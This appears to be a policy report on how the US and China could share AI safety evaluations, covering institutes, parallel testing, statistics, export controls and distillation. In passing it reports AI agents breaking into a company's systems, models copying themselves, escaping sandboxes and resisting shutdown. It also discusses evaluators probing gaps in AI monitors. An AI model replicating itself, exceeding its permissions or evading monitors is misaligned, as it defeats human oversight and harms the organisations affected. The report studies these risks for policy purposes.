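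In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate US AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The force reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Its four leaders come from the intelligence community, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the office that manages federal personnel. None comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department. However, CAISI works with the security agencies through its taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, which NIST says included participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

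In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory would face a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most direct power over releases, because companies must register generative AI services with it and developers must undergo security assessments. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which fits the agency's focus on content. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the talks with Bessent, but the commerce and foreign ministries that join such talks can't direct China's security services or armed forces. Asia Society suggests that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could matter more than the formal negotiators, because he sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration and can bring its warnings to Xi.

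The gap is real, but Asia Society probably overstates how much it explains. Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, but the change of president explains their end at least as well. An evaluator also doesn't need the power to ban a model, and an institute that couldn't block a release would be under less pressure from companies to soften its findings. Each country needs a known route from a bad test result to somebody who can act on it. The transfers to the White House may have shortened that route on the American side while making CAISI less independent.

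### Chinese candidates

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best technical match for CAISI on loss of control. It already tests models for replication, deception and uncontrolled research, and its framework with Concordia AI sets out thresholds that an American evaluator could examine. But the laboratory also builds models. It would have a conflict of interest in testing its own, and other Chinese developers might hesitate to show their unreleased systems to a competitor.

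The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a clearer focus on safety. Its founder, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, so he has experience of both the science and the diplomacy. Asia Society plans to treat whether he is in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how Beijing is approaching the dialogue.

CAICT is closer to the government, which might help its findings reach regulators. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have all evaluated models. Singer and colleagues report that these evaluations test for things as different as damage to China's national image and help with making dangerous chemicals, and that the nature and quality of the tests are sometimes unclear. An American partner would therefore first have to ask CAICT what it means by a safety evaluation.

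CCID is a less likely choice. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find it in CnAISDA, since it has had little to do with AI. CCID also says it provides testing services for China's military industry, which would give opponents in Congress an easy argument against working with it.

### The Energy Department and private evaluators

The US Energy Department has experience that CAISI lacks. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret environment, whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. They also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear conversations and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

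The laboratories would be useful if the two countries began with weapons risks. Asia Society considers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse perhaps the most tractable subject to start with, because neither government wants this knowledge to spread. The laboratories are a poorer fit for loss of control, because their tests measure what a model knows about weapons and Chinese engineers could not enter a Top Secret facility to watch. Congress could widen the department's role, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill proposed, but its classified sites would be no easier to share.

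Private evaluators could do some of the assessing without committing either government. METR has studied models inside several American companies. Concordia AI compares models from both countries and has more contact with foreign safety researchers than most Chinese organisations. The two could run the same public test on the same open-weight model with little official involvement. For unreleased models, they would depend on the companies, which can refuse access or, as METR found at Anthropic, redact the most informative evidence.

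American developers have recently promised more scrutiny. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If the audits give outside evaluators regular access, more organisations will be able to join a shared assessment. However, signing was voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord.

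### The Entity List and other export controls

Some partnerships would need a licence from the US Commerce Department. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to send these organisations goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. BAAI has been on the list since 2025.

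The listing doesn't prevent an American researcher from meeting BAAI's staff or discussing published papers. But if an American institute sent CnAISDA an unpublished replication test, with its software and scoring rules, the network might pass it to BAAI and create a legal problem for the sender. Sending it to a single unlisted member would be safer.

Export rules can also cover the model being tested. The June 2026 action against Anthropic's Fable 5 barred "foreign nationals" from using it, partly because officials feared adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. A similar order would stop Chinese evaluators from using an American model even if their institute had never been on the Entity List. The Commerce Department could license an exception for a joint test, but CAISI's senior officials now answer to the White House, so Lutnick might not be able to arrange both the licence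 and the test himself.

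## What forms of shared assessment have been proposed, and how would each work?

The proposals range from having scientists from both countries agree on what published evidence shows, which is the simplest, to having American and Chinese engineers test a model together, which is the most demanding. Between these, the two countries could exchange methods and warning signs, run the same test separately on one open-weight model, or accept each other's results. Experts in both countries have argued for exchanging methods. A Chinese state-media account raised the idea of joint testing in August 2026, with conditions. Accepting each other's results is further off, because two institutes can get very different scores from the same model unless they first agree on many details.

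### A common scientific judgement

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the US and China have to a shared assessment. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which American and Chinese officials attended. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review published research and record where they disagree. They do not run their own tests or recommend policies.

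China backed the 2026 edition, but the US government declined to, although it had supported the previous one. Chinese policy experts also draw on it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited it in May to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

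The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must summarise the evidence on AI every year. Their summaries must exclude military AI and must not prescribe policy. When the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States was one of two countries that voted against. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese members.

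The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series, went further by naming things AI should never do. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication or self-improvement, seeking power, helping to build weapons, serious cyberattacks and deception. Neither government signed the statement.

The first red line rules out AI that copies or improves itself unless people have explicitly approved this and helped with it. Even with this wording, it is unclear whether Fudan's models crossed the line, because they copied themselves with permission.

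Scientists could also agree on which models to test. The GCSP commentary reports a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, to start with models that were trained using at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and are also much more capable than earlier models. South Korean rules and TC260's framework already use markers near the bottom of that range. Such a threshold is easy to check without revealing much about a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so the Strategic Foresight Group accepts that it would need regular review.

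The main objection to expert panels is that they work slowly and can judge only what somebody has published. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found that models' abilities were too low for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, and its staff had seen signs of trouble since May that no outside expert knew about. But a panel doesn't require either country to reveal anything, and its American and Chinese scientists could agree in advance on which kinds of test count as good evidence. Their governments would then have one less thing to argue about after an incident.

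### Exchanging methods and warning signs

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose making the official dialogue a regular exchange between technical experts rather than a negotiation. Each side would explain how it tests models before release, how it attacks them to find weaknesses, and how it reduces the risks. Neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's.

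They take the word "parallel" for this approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans would keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The two leaders negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had his own reasons for it and would have followed it anyway.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with cyberattacks, weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. They don't list loss of control as a separate risk, but they would include techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. An exchange on those techniques would probably cover sandbox escapes, which are among the best-documented warning signs of 2026.

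Chinese experts have made similar suggestions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in May for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and for "joint or parallel scenario exercises". In these exercises, officials rehearse a crisis on paper, for example by deciding whom to call after finding copies of an American model on servers in a third country. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to exchange evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), as long as the exchange was reciprocal. She warned, according to the same newsletter, that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

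Each institute could run the other's replication test on a model of its choice, keep the score private, and report any unclear instructions or software failures. Both would get a better test without learning anything about each other's models.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that experts could discuss without spreading dangerous abilities or revealing how capable a country's models are. Their list of lower-risk subjects includes technical details of testing for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. That would cover much of the work on deception and resistance to shutdown, so testing methods may be easier to exchange for loss of control than for biological weapons.

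The two countries could also share warning signs. At forums in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren presented an "indications and warning" method for loss of control (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). A team at IST developed it from the practice of intelligence agencies. Analysts begin with an event they fear, list the things that would probably happen first, and then watch for them. Before an invasion, for instance, an army might cancel leave and move fuel and field hospitals towards the border. None of these proves that an attack is coming, but several together would justify an alarm.

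The two governments could agree on a list of warning signs for loss of control, watch for them at home and notify each other when several appear together. The signs might include an agent using passwords that nobody gave it, switching off a log or moving model weights to an unfamiliar server. This would cover models that companies use only internally, which tests before release can miss. Chinese officials could cite Xi's July call for early warning to support the idea.

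Critics worry that such exchanges would produce only talk. Kimmel thinks both governments may have reasons to want that outcome, such as a line for a summit statement or an excuse to delay binding rules. The 2024 Geneva talks, where the Chinese side pressed for relief from export controls, are a bad precedent. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should again reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

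One reply is that even a lopsided exchange can be worthwhile. The Center for American Progress argues that Americans would benefit from publishing research on controlling AI even if China did not, because Chinese developers might build it into open-weight models used worldwide. It also suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and taking questions from the Chinese side. The United States would give up little by doing this, since OpenAI has already published its account, and it might learn from the questions what Chinese experts knew.

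### Parallel tests of one open-weight model

In a parallel test, two institutes download the same open-weight model and compare checksums, short codes calculated from the files, to confirm that their copies are identical. Each runs an agreed task on its own machines, and they exchange scores and logs. They don't need the developer's permission, and neither has to show a secret model to a rival.

The purpose of evaluating a model that anyone can download is to test the evaluators, even though people worry more about other models. Chemistry laboratories do something similar when they all measure the same sample of water. If one reports twice as much lead as the rest, the problem is in that laboratory's method.

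Government testing bodies already run joint AI tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, but not China. UK AISI counts three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The first used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

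The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. An American institute testing in English and a Chinese institute testing in Mandarin could therefore report different but correct results for the same model.

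*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 79 tasks on each. The participants tested two models in nine languages, including Mandarin, and graded them using two other models and human reviewers. The United States belongs to the network but does not appear among the participants in this exercise or the second one.

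Besides translating the tasks, the participants had to discuss which parts of the code for the agents' tools to translate. One of the tested models officially supported only three of the nine languages, and one of the grading models supported only English. A poor score in Mandarin might therefore mean that the agent was unsafe, or that either the agent or the grader understood Mandarin badly.

The tools could also change the result. In some of the original tests, a language model generated the tools' outputs, so an agent could take the same action twice and get different outputs. Seah and colleagues replaced those tools with ones that always behaved the same way. The new tools only simulated actions such as sending money, which made the exercise safer but less realistic.

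Results also depended on the scoring rules. Refusing a task counted as a pass if the task was malicious and a failure if it was innocent. In one group of tasks, an agent that couldn't work its tools also failed, so a clumsy model could look less safe than a skilled one. The treatment of software crashes also affects the pass rate. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and can't finish ten because of crashes, its pass rate is 60% when all tasks are counted, as the network did, and 67% when the crashes are left out.

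Three members of the network ran the cybersecurity part of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues separately analyse how different prompts affected that part and how bugs in the virtual machines did. Although the network's members are mostly allies who had practised together before, they still treated working out how to test agents as the main goal, ahead of the scores.

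### Two institutes, one model

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute run the same replication task on the same open-weight model. The Americans count five successes in ten runs and the Chinese count nine. The gap looks large, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A common way to measure this is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For a success rate of p in n runs, it is

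(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The formula gives a range of about 24% to 76% for the American institute and 60% to 98% for the Chinese one. These ranges overlap, so a true rate of 70% could have produced both scores. If the true rate was the same at both institutes, chance alone would divide the 14 successes at least this unevenly about 14% of the time. That is too often to conclude that either institute made a mistake, but it doesn't prove that their tests were equivalent.

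If each institute instead does 100 runs and they count 50 and 90 successes, the intervals shrink to about 40% to 60% and 83% to 94%. They no longer overlap, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Since the weights are identical, the institutes must have run or scored the test differently, even if they believed they followed the same protocol.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a network fault spoiled 40 American runs in one afternoon, the formula would count them as 40 separate failures, and the institute's score would look far more certain than it should. The institutes would see the shared fault in the logs, so they need to exchange logs as well as totals.

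Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Each institute would need about 290 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 70% and 80%. Those runs could take 24 days on one machine at two hours each, the limit Fudan set for larger models. The institutes would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters to them.

Once the two institutes know that their scores really differ, they can look for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. The American institute might rerun the task with the Chinese time limit but change nothing else. If its score rose from 50% to 85%, the time limit would explain most of the gap. If it stayed at 50%, the institute could try the Chinese prompt.

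### What a protocol must fix

Each thing that could explain the gap is something the protocol has to settle. For a replication task, the list is fairly long.

| What to fix | How it could change the score |
|---|---|
| Model | One institute may run a compressed copy that makes more mistakes, or set the model to answer more randomly |
| Prompt | The wording or language may make the model more willing to help, or better at understanding the task |
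| Tools | A model that can read error messages has a better chance of repairing a failed installation |
| Machine | Software that is already installed, or login details in the prompt, can remove the hardest steps |
| Limits | More time, computing or attempts give the model more chances to recover from mistakes |
| Success | A copy that answers a greeting may still be unable to carry out tasks or make another copy |
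| Odd cases | Refusals, crashes and cheating may count as failures, or the institute may leave them out |
| Grading | A human and an automated grader may disagree about the same log |
| Number of runs | An institute that stops when it likes the score will bias the result |

A protocol that fixed every item could still produce a misleading result, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A low score would then show little about what the second model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings need not be.

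The two institutes could deal with this by each reporting two scores. They would produce the first using exactly the same prompt and settings, to check that their equipment and grading agreed. For the second, each would try to get the best performance it could within the same budget and record every change it made. If the second scores differed widely, the institute with the lower score would know that it had probably underestimated the model. Both should take the higher score more seriously when the ability is dangerous.

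The network's guide is a good starting point, but it covers only part of what the United States and China would need. It concentrates on automated tests of capability and doesn't cover propensity. Tests of agents, which include any realistic replication task, raise further problems that the guide leaves to other documents.

### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would follow the parallel tests, once the institutes had matching scores on several open-weight models, including some that usually failed. Each institute would then test its own country's models by the common protocol and send the other a report with the model version, the settings and the result of every run. The other institute would accept the report for that version only, so a new version would need a new test. Each side might also have the right to ask for logs or repeat a few runs.

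GCSP's commentary predicts that governments will keep some evaluations classified and that scientists will standardise others for open international use. Only the open evaluations could support a shared US–China assessment, because neither country can accept the result of a test it knows nothing about.

An institute that wanted its country's models to look harmless could follow the protocol but make little effort to draw out their capabilities. It might choose a weak prompt, get a low score and report it truthfully. The other side would see nothing wrong in the logs. This problem is worst for findings that a model cannot replicate itself, which are the results governments would most like to receive.

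The two countries could reduce the problem by initially recognising each other's warnings but not each other's reassurances. A report that a country's own model can copy itself onto a protected server is easier to believe than a report that it cannot, because the institute has little reason to make its own country's model look dangerous. The institute might want to show off the model's abilities, but the logs of a successful run are hard to fake convincingly if the protocol requires enough detail. This mutual recognition would be limited, but it would cover the cases that call for urgent action.

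Unequal access is another difficulty. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American ones are closed, so China would have to take American reports on trust while the United States could check Chinese ones. Cai's principle of reciprocity rules out this sort of arrangement. American developers could reduce the imbalance by letting a Chinese institute repeat a small number of runs on a public model through the developers' servers, but this would not cover unreleased models.

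### Joint testing and a possible host

Joint testing would avoid this reliance on the other side's reports, because evaluators from both countries would watch the same test.

The idea has some support in Chinese state media. On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary titled *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"). It says the two sides can jointly test and jointly restrict (可以共同测试、共同限制) capabilities that could really cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress translates this as "joint testing and possible regulation", but the Chinese pairs testing with restriction, so an American negotiator who accepted joint testing should expect to discuss joint restriction too.

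The commentary sets two conditions. First, all the participants must jointly draw the line between dangerous capabilities and normal development, and nobody may secretly interfere with normal development. Second, the United States must show that its rules bind its own companies. It should investigate them, publish how and why they identify users, and have third parties audit them. The commentary concludes that the two countries cannot have a substantive discussion until the United States has done this.

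Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that Beijing often uses this account to signal its thinking, but the commentary is not an official offer. It doesn't specify which capabilities it means, and most of it attacks Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already mostly meets the second condition because of state investigations of OpenAI and upcoming audits in Illinois. A Chinese official could answer that those audits don't start until 2028 and that the federal review framework is secret.

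One complaint in the commentary might be a practical starting point for a shared assessment. Yuyuan Tantian objects that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which it decides for itself which actions need the user's permission, and that the company turned this mode on by default on 14 August. Engineers can test whether Chinese and American agents exceed the permissions a person gave them. Exceeding permissions is also close to the behaviour in the July incidents.

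Some in the United States support joint testing without a wider agreement. According to a summary by ITIF, an American technology think tank, Daniel Castro argues that the two countries could cooperate on red-team testing without common laws. The Center for American Progress wants a working group of officials, scientists and companies to explore what the Chinese proposal means, but expects Washington to consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism.

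Because of the access joint testing requires, the institutes would probably have to begin with open-weight models on isolated machines. Even friendly competitors find it hard to go further than that. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. They did not reach an agreement, even though they are under the same laws and would have been testing products that anyone can buy.

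A third country could host the assessment. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has already done much of this work for the network. In the network's third exercise, it ran the tests on fraud and leaks with its own testing software and gave the other participants grading instructions. Native speakers in each country then checked the results in their own languages. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the aim as a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages.

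The United States and China could each contribute tasks, which Singapore's staff would run on servers that neither country controlled. The staff would give both countries the same logs at the same time. They could start with an open-weight model from each country. If that went well, developers could connect a closed model to the test without handing over its weights.

China might not see Singapore as neutral, because Singapore belongs to a network that includes the United States and excludes China. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's exclusion unfortunate. The network could invite a Chinese institute to one exercise as a guest, which would let both sides see how a hosted test works before committing to one. The United States would also have to agree, and it has recently taken little part in the exercises.

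### What experienced negotiators expect

Kimmel surveyed 13 people in 2026 about what an official dialogue on AI safety could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on unofficial dialogues. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance of real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

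Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The experts from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Kimmel explains that the first three are threats that experts can discuss in technical terms and on which the two governments' interests mostly align. Loss of control was not in the leading group, and any topic connected with it must have scored 50% or less for feasibility among the former officials.

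The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. With seven former officials, one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 would move the group's average by 0.4 points. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the group of negotiators included no former Chinese officials. The survey is better evidence that people who have negotiated with China are pessimistic than of how they would rank AI topics.

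At least one Chinese scholar, Huang Jingyang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is similarly cautious. He argued in October that the two countries could cooperate only voluntarily, because compliance is difficult to check and checking it touches on each country's control of its own technology. He expected them to notify each other of misuse and abnormal incidents, and their scientists to hold exchanges. Such cooperation would allow an exchange of methods and perhaps parallel tests, but not mutual recognition.

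The former officials' confidence in repairing open-source software may be the most useful result for work on replication. Much of the internet runs on that software, so repairs would close many of the routes a model could use to spread. If two institutes ran a replication task against common open-source programs, they could give both countries a list of flaws to fix, even if they never agreed on what the model's score meant.

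## What would sharing results give away?

Sharing risk definitions and general test methods would give away little, because both countries already publish most of them. Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, detailed logs and scores for unreleased models are much more sensitive, and the weights of a closed model are the most sensitive. Export controls and secrecy laws could also block an exchange that engineers on both sides consider harmless. Technical safeguards can hide models and tasks from a rival, but they can't ensure that a country submits its most dangerous model or tests it properly.

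### From definitions to weights

An evaluation contains several layers of information, and the two countries could share some without the others.

| Layer | What a rival could gain | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definition | Knowledge of what worries officials | Mostly |
| Test method | A way to measure its own models | Often, as with RepliBench and the Fudan experiments; the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified |
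| Tasks | Material for training its own models | Partly |
| Elicitation techniques | More ability from models it already has | Basic ones are; the best are often private |
| Scores | An estimate of what a model can do and how fast models are improving | For many released models, but rarely for unreleased ones |
| Access to the model | Answers to train on, and weaknesses in its safeguards | For released models, with restrictions |
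| Weights | The whole model, to run, retrain or strip of safeguards | For most leading Chinese models, but not the leading American ones |

A large private set of replication tasks could help a rival train a better hacking agent, even without any scores. If a computer can grade a task, a developer can use that task for training by having a model attempt it thousands of times and rewarding the successes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories used its Claude models partly to obtain material for this kind of training, and that DeepSeek had Claude do the grading.

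Logs are also sensitive, because they record every command the model gave and often its written reasoning. A rival might learn from a score that a model can break into a certain kind of server, and could learn from the log how to do it.

Access to released models is a smaller concession. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A Chinese institute would still need special permission to test Claude, because Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially in China.

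### Why research scores reveal more than replication scores

A replication score describes what one model can do now. It can reveal skill at hacking, but learning that a model can copy itself does little to help a rival build a better one. Both countries would also respond in much the same way, by repairing servers and watching for copies.

A score for autonomous research can also help a rival predict how quickly a laboratory will advance. Suppose an American laboratory normally needs 12 months to develop its next generation of models, and a test shows that AI now makes the whole process 1.5 times faster. The next generation would take eight months. A Chinese laboratory that was three months behind and working at the old speed would need 15 months to reach the same level, so its lag would grow from three months to seven.

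Chinese officials who saw that score might put more money into their own laboratories, cut safety testing to save time, or try to steal the American weights before the gap widened. A low score would also be useful, because it would suggest they had time to catch up. American officials could use a Chinese score in similar ways.

Developers already treat this information differently from other safety results. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's study. Google DeepMind announced in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. Even that kind of announcement could become revealing if the company made it regularly and then stopped, because a rival could guess that its progress had sped up significantly.

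Propensity tests are less sensitive than either. If an American model resists being switched off, the result is embarrassing and possibly dangerous, but it reveals little about how powerful the country's AI is. The two countries could probably share results on shutdown or sabotage more easily than scores on research tests, as long as the logs did not also expose the model's best work.

### Bucknall's four risks

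Bucknall and colleagues analysed which areas of technical AI safety rivals could cooperate on. They rated four areas on whether the work would advance AI everywhere, whether it would help a rival catch up, whether it would expose other national secrets, and whether it would give someone a chance to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
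|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Common protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The main risk of sharing evaluations is that they could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to the American power grid, for instance, evaluators need to know a lot about the grid's defences. A general replication test on an artificial network avoids much of this problem. Bucknall and colleagues also expect little risk from sharing the software that runs evaluations, as opposed to the tests themselves, and they doubt that a partner could misuse a joint test without anyone noticing.

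These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the researchers don't weigh them against the benefits of cooperating. The ratings also date from April 2025, before models broke into real companies during tests. The rating for cyber evaluations would probably be higher now.

UK AISI now attacks companies' AI monitors to find what they miss, and a list of those gaps would help anyone trying to get a harmful agent past them. That makes it especially hard to defend Bucknall and colleagues' suggestion that rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the risks of evaluating the models directly. The two countries could still share general monitoring methods, and report specific gaps only to the company that needs to fix them.

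### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges in three months from accounts associated with Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

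The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies that month also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The two governments had discussed it in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

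It is unclear how much China has gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

A joint test would produce far fewer answers than these campaigns. If an institute ran a replication task 290 times and each run took 100 steps, it would collect 29,000 exchanges, less than 0.2% of the 16 million. But a small number of good answers can still be useful. In 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

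Safety evaluators rely on the model's written reasoning, but it may also be the most useful part of a log for distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain such reasoning from Claude, and it has since introduced protections that sharply reduce how much they can extract. A Chinese evaluator would probably need an exception from Anthropic to see the full reasoning. As a compromise, the institutes could let visiting evaluators read it on site without taking copies.

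### American export rules

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly the law could interrupt a test. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored Fable worldwide after the government relaxed the controls on 30 June.

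The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also casts doubt on this reading, because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model, but the essay responds that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt software in the form a computer runs.

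The Harvard Law Review essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop another controlled item. Under that theory, an American institute might be free to send China a test score but need a licence to send a test log containing working attack code. Test software that is already widely available would be safer to send, because the rules exempt it.

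The June episode also suggests a way to permit a joint test. Two weeks after the original letter, the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could in theory add a Chinese institute to such a list, but that would be hard to defend politically because one of the letter's legal grounds was the risk of models reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China.

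Companies may also hesitate to share results with their own government. The restriction followed a demonstration that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, the official responsible for export controls told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does such assessments. CAISI, the centre most likely to exchange results with China, is therefore also a source of evidence for restricting foreigners' access to American models.

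### Chinese secrecy laws and fears

Chinese law gives an institute several reasons to refuse an exchange. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and its implementing rules, organisations need a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, and requires official bodies to protect "work secrets" that are not state secrets. An institute that tests models for a ministry could easily hold both. The counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, also covers data related to "national security and interests", so an engineer who sent the wrong file could personally be in serious trouble.

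Since 2021, China has barred people from giving undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese institute ran a replication test and the model exploited an undisclosed flaw in American software, the institute could tell the company that made the software, but not CAISI. A shared test would need an official exception or a network containing only published flaws.

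Chinese officials also have reason to worry about where their information would go. Bove reports that Anthropic, as part of its truce with the administration, promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A Chinese developer might reasonably expect anything it showed an American laboratory or CAISI to reach the NSA, which spies on foreign communications.

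The companies are not as close to the state as this suggests. Bove also recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But after the June restriction, a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on Anthropic's independence.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

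Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies' policy seems to be to say much less about a dangerous ability when somebody might use the result to cause harm.

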